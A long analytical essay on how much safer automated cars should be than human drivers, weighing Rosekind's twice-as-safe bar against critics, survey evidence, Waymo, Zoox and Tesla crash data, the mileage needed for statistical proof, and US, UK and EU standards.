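Total deaths can also fall while the risk to some people rises. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that a reduction in deaths may be unethical if it makes one group safer by putting another at greater risk, and gives the example of fewer deaths in vehicles but more among cyclists. Suppose that of every 100 people killed, 80 are in vehicles and 20 are walking or cycling. If automated cars halved the deaths in vehicles but raised the others by half,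 the total would fall to 70 while pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose to 30.

Counting total lives saved can't answer this objection, because it treats that trade as a success. Rosekind's condition about new risks covers it, at least in spirit, and Koopman explicitly required that automated vehicles not shift risk onto vulnerable groups. But the trade is not inevitable. Waymo's own figures, as Slotkin reports them, show that its cars have 93 percent fewer pedestrian injuries and 84 percent fewer cyclist crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

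Koopman mainly objected that the cars might not be safer at all. He testified in July 2023 that there was no evidence yet that automated driving would reduce road deaths, and he called the hope that it would "an aspirational goal, not a certainty." By then, driverless cars had run over fire hoses, dragged downed power lines and hit a stopped bus. He warned Congress not to pass laws favoring the industry out of "manufactured urgency" about road deaths.

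If he was right, delay caused no extra deaths, because no automated cars were yet safer than human drivers. This doesn't undermine Rosekind's conclusion, since he wanted to deploy only cars that were much safer than people. But Koopman had identified a common misuse of the argument, in which a company cites the lives its cars could save as a reason it shouldn't have to show that they save lives. The crash data for Waymo have improved a great deal since he testified, but they are little evidence of how safe other companies' cars are. Proving a lower death rate also takes far more miles than proving a lower crash rate.

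Deborah Hersman, who then led the National Safety Council, a nonprofit that campaigns against preventable deaths, raised a different problem at the 2016 Senate hearing. The US road death rate was more than double that of other high-income countries, she said, and a lack of automated vehicles was not the reason. She blamed the country's unwillingness to take difficult steps that were already known to work, and estimated what some of them could save each year:

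- 3,000 to 5,000 lives if everyone wore a seat belt
- 10,000 lives if nobody drove drunk
- 10,000 lives if every car had automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning and blind spot detection

These figures overlap, since a drunk driver may also be unbelted, so they can't be added together. But each is larger than the 1,750 lives from the worked example, and none depends on self-driving cars.

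This is a strong objection to treating automated cars as the main answer to road deaths, but a weaker one to deploying them. A country can deploy automated cars and also adopt the measures Hersman favored, and she supported doing both. Her measures are also slow to take full effect. Electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, became mandatory on new cars by the 2012 model year. Only 40 percent of registered vehicles had it in 2015, and in one forecast it would not reach the whole fleet until the 2040s. Automated cars would also spread slowly as older cars were replaced, which is another reason an early start saves so many lives in RAND's scenarios.

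Rosekind's argument refutes the case for waiting until automated cars are perfect, but hardly anyone seems to defend waiting that long. Rosekind named no one who did, and RAND's 2016 commentary predicted only that "some will insist" on eliminating all risk. Even Koopman, one of the industry's toughest critics, told Congress that the technology "will never be perfectly safe." The actual dispute is about how much safer than human drivers the cars should be, and his argument includes no number for that.

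### How safe do people want the cars to be?

Surveys suggest that many people want self-driving cars to be much safer than Rosekind would require. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people how acceptable they found a series of traffic risks, such as one death per a given number of people. Half rated the risks of human-driven cars and half rated those of self-driving cars. For the same share of people to accept the risk, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. The respondents were a convenience sample from the Chinese city of Tianjin, according to Insurance Journal (2018), so they may not represent even that city.

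But the result also held in South Korea, where Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey for *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. The average ratio for fatal risks was 5.5 there, against 4.7 in China. For crashes that only damaged property, it was 3.5 in both countries.

To find out why, they asked 292 Chinese students to imagine riding either with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, each exactly as safe as the average human driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving car because they trusted it less, not because it frightened them more. The researchers warned that a lenient policy like RAND's might backfire if the resulting crashes put people off the cars.

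Still, these ratios make poor legal thresholds, because people evidently set a much stricter standard in a questionnaire than they accept in daily life. Half of the South Korean respondents would accept human-driven cars only at about an eighth of the country's actual death rate, and in China the figure was about a ninetieth.

Overconfidence may explain part of the demand for safety. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that people think they drive more safely than they do, and that the safer they think they are, the more safety they require of an automated car. Drivers who believe they are twice as safe as average would see no benefit in a car that only met Rosekind's standard. Some drivers would be right, because the average includes drunk drivers. A sober, careful person could be less safe in a car only slightly better than that average.

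Four to five times as safe means 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths per mile, which is within the range that RAND treated as nearly perfect. By RAND's estimates, more people would therefore die if a regulator waited for cars to meet the public's stated preference.

### The dispute in 2026

Driverless cars now carry passengers, and Slotkin argues in a July 2026 essay that people hold machines to a double standard, which "allows people to die" by slowing the adoption of safer cars. He describes a power failure in December 2025 that darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at some intersections to wait for remote staff, and this made the news even though no Waymo crashed. On an average day in the US, about 115 people die in crashes with human drivers.

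Marco Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, thinks judging automated cars against human drivers sets the standard too low. He compares it to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. He presents a rule from the campaign group Families for Safe Streets that would require the cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no less safe in any condition they are approved for. The required average would later rise toward a hundred times safer. His model is commercial aviation, where independent experts certify a system before it carries passengers. He says flying is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger-mile.

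The second half of the rule answers the worry about averages well, at least for different roads and weather. A company could not use an excellent record on quiet daytime streets to make up for a bad one at night. The seat belt comparison is less convincing. If regulators keep a slightly safer car off the road, its passengers will mostly travel with a human driver instead, and more of them will die.

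Conner would reply that a high standard changes what companies build. He thinks early evidence shows that cars can be ten times as safe as human drivers, since Waymo claims its cars are already roughly eight to 12 times safer. For a company that already meets the standard, lives would be lost only because of the time certification takes. The standard would hold back competitors whose cars were, say, three times as safe as human drivers, and whether that saved lives would depend on how much sooner it led them to make cars that were ten times as safe.

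## Can a twice-as-safe bar be checked, and has any automated car met it?

Conner's tenfold rule and Rosekind's twofold bar both assume that someone can measure how many times safer a car is. This is now possible for injuries at one company, Waymo. Its driverless cars have well under half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers in the same cities, and outside researchers have found much the same. Nobody can yet show this for deaths, and Waymo's American competitors haven't published the mileage needed for a comparison.

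### What "twice as safe" leaves open

In Rosekind's example, an automated car brakes hard for a child, resulting in a bumper tap. The tap counts against the car if regulators count crashes, but probably not at all if they count injuries. If the child would otherwise have died, the braking saved a life, but no database records that.

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from 17 mph to 6, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), and Waymo said a human driver could not have slowed as quickly. In a tally of injury crashes, this one counts the same as a collision at full speed.

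Whether an automated car meets the twice-as-safe bar can depend on the human benchmark. In 2015 US drivers injured 0.78 people per million miles. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, so measured against the national figure, its cars are only about 1.2 times safer than people and miss the bar. Waymo's own benchmark for human drivers in its cities is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which makes its cars 5.6 times safer.

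Waymo's benchmark is the fairer of the two. It covers the counties where the cars operate and gives more weight to the areas where they drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. It leaves out freeways, where human drivers crash less often per mile, and adds an estimate of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It also counts vehicles in crashes rather than people hurt.

A robotaxi company counts only its own miles and every crash its cars are in, so the human rate it is compared with has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles. US police reports for 2022 cover 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Using the number of crashes by mistake would understate the human rate by a factor of almost 1.8, and a car that was twice as safe as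 a human driver would look barely safer.

Rosekind also left open whether the comparison should be with average drivers or only with sober, attentive ones.

### How many miles would prove it?

The twofold bar still needs a confidence level, and researchers usually ask for 95 percent. If harmful events happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5 percent when *rm* is about 3. So a fleet that has driven 3/*r* miles without a harmful event has shown, with 95 percent confidence, that its true rate is below *r*.

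Human drivers caused 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles in 2015, so cars twice as safe would cause 0.56. Showing that automated cars meet this rate would take about 535 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate). Half the human injury rate is 39 per 100 million miles, and showing that would take only about 7.7 million miles without an injury. In late 2025, Waymo's cars were covering almost 15 million miles a month. At that pace, they would drive the first distance in about three years and the second in about two weeks.

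The death test is very hard to pass, even for a car that meets the bar. A car exactly twice as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over 535 million miles, and would have only a 5 percent chance of causing none. Even a car ten times as safe would cause at least one death almost half the time. A fleet with one death could still pass, but it would need about 850 million miles in total, and a fleet with two would need about 1.1 billion.

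A smaller improvement takes many more miles to prove. Kalra, the RAND researcher, estimated that demonstrating a 20 percent lower death rate would take 5 billion miles of driving. Human drivers would cause about 56 deaths in that distance and the safer cars about 45, a gap just large enough to rule out chance. So the twofold bar, though harder to meet, is easier to check than the lower bar she favored.

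### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crashes with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance, regardless of fault. The crash counts are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo publishes. The ranges are 95 percent intervals based on those counts, and they ignore any uncertainty in the human benchmark.

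| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Times safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 19 (7 to 94) |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 5.5 (4.4 to 6.9) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 5.6 (4.8 to 6.5) |

The low end of every range is well above two, even in the first row, where "19 times safer" is a loose estimate because it rests on only three crashes.

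Waymo's researchers had earlier published the method in a journal, using data from the first 56.7 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the largest gain at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes between vehicles was 96 percent lower than for human drivers. The confidence interval was 87 to 99 percent, or about 8 to 100 times safer. Waymo's cars did not have a significantly higher rate than human drivers for any of the 11 crash types studied.

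The gains are much smaller in rear-end crashes, the type in Rosekind's example. In the latest data, Waymo's cars had 88 such crashes with an injury, against 169 expected from human drivers. That makes Waymo 1.9 times as safe, just short of his bar. Other drivers were probably at fault in most of these crashes. Of 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed from August 2025 to March 2026, 48 involved another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind, and in six of those the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle.

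Whether Waymo meets the bar for deaths is still unsettled. The company does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. How many more it needs depends on the benchmark. IIHS researchers counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, about twice the national death rate, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. To prove a rate half as high, Waymo would need about 272 million miles without a fatal crash, almost exactly what it had driven by June. But its driverless cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. Understanding AI reports that a motorcyclist died that September after running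 into the back of a Waymo and landing in the path of another car. With two fatal crashes, the distance needed rises to about 570 million miles.

### Doubts about the figures

Waymo chose the method, wrote the journal paper and has a business to promote. Zipper (January 2026) maintained in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open. The crash reports are less of a worry than Waymo's authorship of the paper suggests, because federal rules require the company to file them and anyone can download them and redo the calculations.

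IIHS has since done its own analysis. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on hundreds of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one, counting "maybe" as yes. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. This is the 68 percent reduction mentioned earlier, and it makes the cars 3.1 times safer (range 2.5 to 4). For injury crashes the reduction was 81 percent, or 5.3 times safer (range about 3 to 9). That is very close to Waymo's own result from a different method, although IIHS still had to take the mileage from Waymo.

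In San Francisco, Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35 percent lower than the human rate, which makes it 1.5 times as safe and short of the twofold bar. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. The IIHS figures fit that explanation, since more than half of the recorded human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with less than a third in Phoenix. Many minor crashes in San Francisco were therefore probably never reported to the police. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about a quarter of the human rate. Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly above the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes.

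Understanding AI's review of who caused the crashes needs more caution, because it relied on descriptions that the companies wrote. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read such descriptions from all the operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. Jang therefore used the contact data, which support the review's general picture without relying on the companies' wording. Among the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

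#### Is the average driver too easy to beat?

Teoh and colleagues wrote that "simply having lower crash rates than humans" does not make a deployment safe, since the human figure includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring what its cars change on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo's cars are 5.6 times safer than average on injury crashes, so they would fall short of being twice as safe as sober, attentive drivers only if those drivers' injury crash rate per mile were below about 36 percent of the average, as it may well be for some people.

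The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, Waymo's advantage on injury crashes falls from 5.6 times to about 3.8.

#### Easier roads and empty cars

Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The institute excluded freeways for both groups but could not match the streets more closely. Waymo's weighting by location partly corrects for this difference, but it cannot adjust for the time of day. None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, so the results provide little evidence of how safe its cars would be in a Minneapolis winter.

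Many of the cars also had nobody inside to hurt, as when a robotaxi is on its way to a passenger. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. Jang estimated that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone is injured. A rough correction to the IIHS numbers assumes that the empty cars' crashes would have hurt someone as often as the occupied cars' did, and counts every crash of unknown severity as an injury. Waymo would then be about 2.9 times safer instead of 5.3. With so few crashes, the true figure could be close to two.

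Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by 82 percent too. This is persuasive, so the airbag row in the table is probably the best single test of how well the cars drive.

#### What crash rates miss

In October 2025 a Waymo took a wrong turn onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Understanding AI counts this among Waymo's most serious mistakes. The company's comparison omits the crash because nothing touched the Waymo, and police data don't list vehicles that weren't touched either. The comparison also excludes freeways.

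Violations that don't end in a crash are also missing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with its lights flashing. The company updated its software on November 17 and said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district then reported five more incidents that month. In December Waymo told NHTSA it was recalling the software in 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is investigating further incidents from January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports one more on March 25, after the district had documented over 20.

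This doesn't cancel the injury record, but it shows that a car can be several times safer on average and still keep making one dangerous mistake that most licensed drivers know to avoid. A twice-as-safe bar based on crashes would not have caught the problem, but an ordinary traffic rule did.

The published data also end in June, so they exclude a November 16 crash in Phoenix involving two Waymos. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that one person had life-threatening injuries and two others were hurt. Police were still investigating. The measure counts vehicles, so this crash could count twice. If it did, the serious-injury estimate would drop from 19 times safer to about 12.

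### Zoox and Tesla

Zoox, where Rosekind worked after NHTSA, has driven about 3 million autonomous miles. By March 2026, NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). In July the company recalled its whole fleet of 105 robotaxis, its fourth software recall in about 13 months, because one did not recognize thick smoke in Las Vegas and drove into the scene of a fire.

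The collision count can't be turned into a rate comparable to human drivers', because companies have had to report even trivial contact. The injury data are not much more useful. Understanding AI found five Zoox crashes with a reported injury between August 2025 and March 2026, some of them with a test driver on board. Over 3 million miles, human drivers would injure about two people at the national rate, or be in about 11 injury crashes at Waymo's city benchmark. Without knowing how many miles Zoox drove in those months, and on which streets, nobody can say whether it meets the bar.

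Even less is known about Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin. The company reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, but it redacts the crash descriptions. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Requiring the other companies to publish their mileage would do more to make a twice-as-safe bar enforceable than any improvement in statistical methods.

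### What bar applies now?

In the United States, companies mostly set their own safety targets. Zoox published its safety case framework in August 2026. Its account, reprinted by CleanTechnica as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, gives the target as "significantly safer than a human driver." Zoox estimates how many miles its cars would travel per collision, injury and death, adding up the risks from the software, the vehicle and its remote staff. It compares the estimates with federal crash data, adjusted for the speeds of the roads it uses. Zoox releases new software only if the result meets the target.

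But the account never gives a multiple. The Next Web likewise found that Zoox does not define "significantly" or publish the figure its fleet has reached, so an outsider can't tell whether the target is above or below Rosekind's. Zoox uses separate simulated tests for rare emergencies, which barely affect the averages. In these tests the car need only do at least as well as a typical human driver, though Rosekind had called equivalence "not good enough."

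Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, told Axios that 3 million miles of real driving gave the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That mileage may justify confidence about collisions, but it can't do so for deaths, because a car at half the 2015 death rate would cause one death about every 180 million miles. Zoox's estimate for deaths depends almost entirely on its simulations.

Waymo does not use a multiple such as twice as safe either. It says it decides whether to release software by looking for an "absence of unreasonable risk," and uses crash statistics as a check afterward.

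There are still no federal performance standards for automated driving. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require developers to prepare a safety case, but as introduced it didn't specify how many times safer than human drivers automated cars must be.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers," but it sets no figure. Matching careful drivers would be a stricter test than Rosekind's, which is twice as safe as the average driver, if careful drivers cause less than half the average harm. Under the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, with one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, or between three and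 four times safer than American drivers were in 2015. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk.
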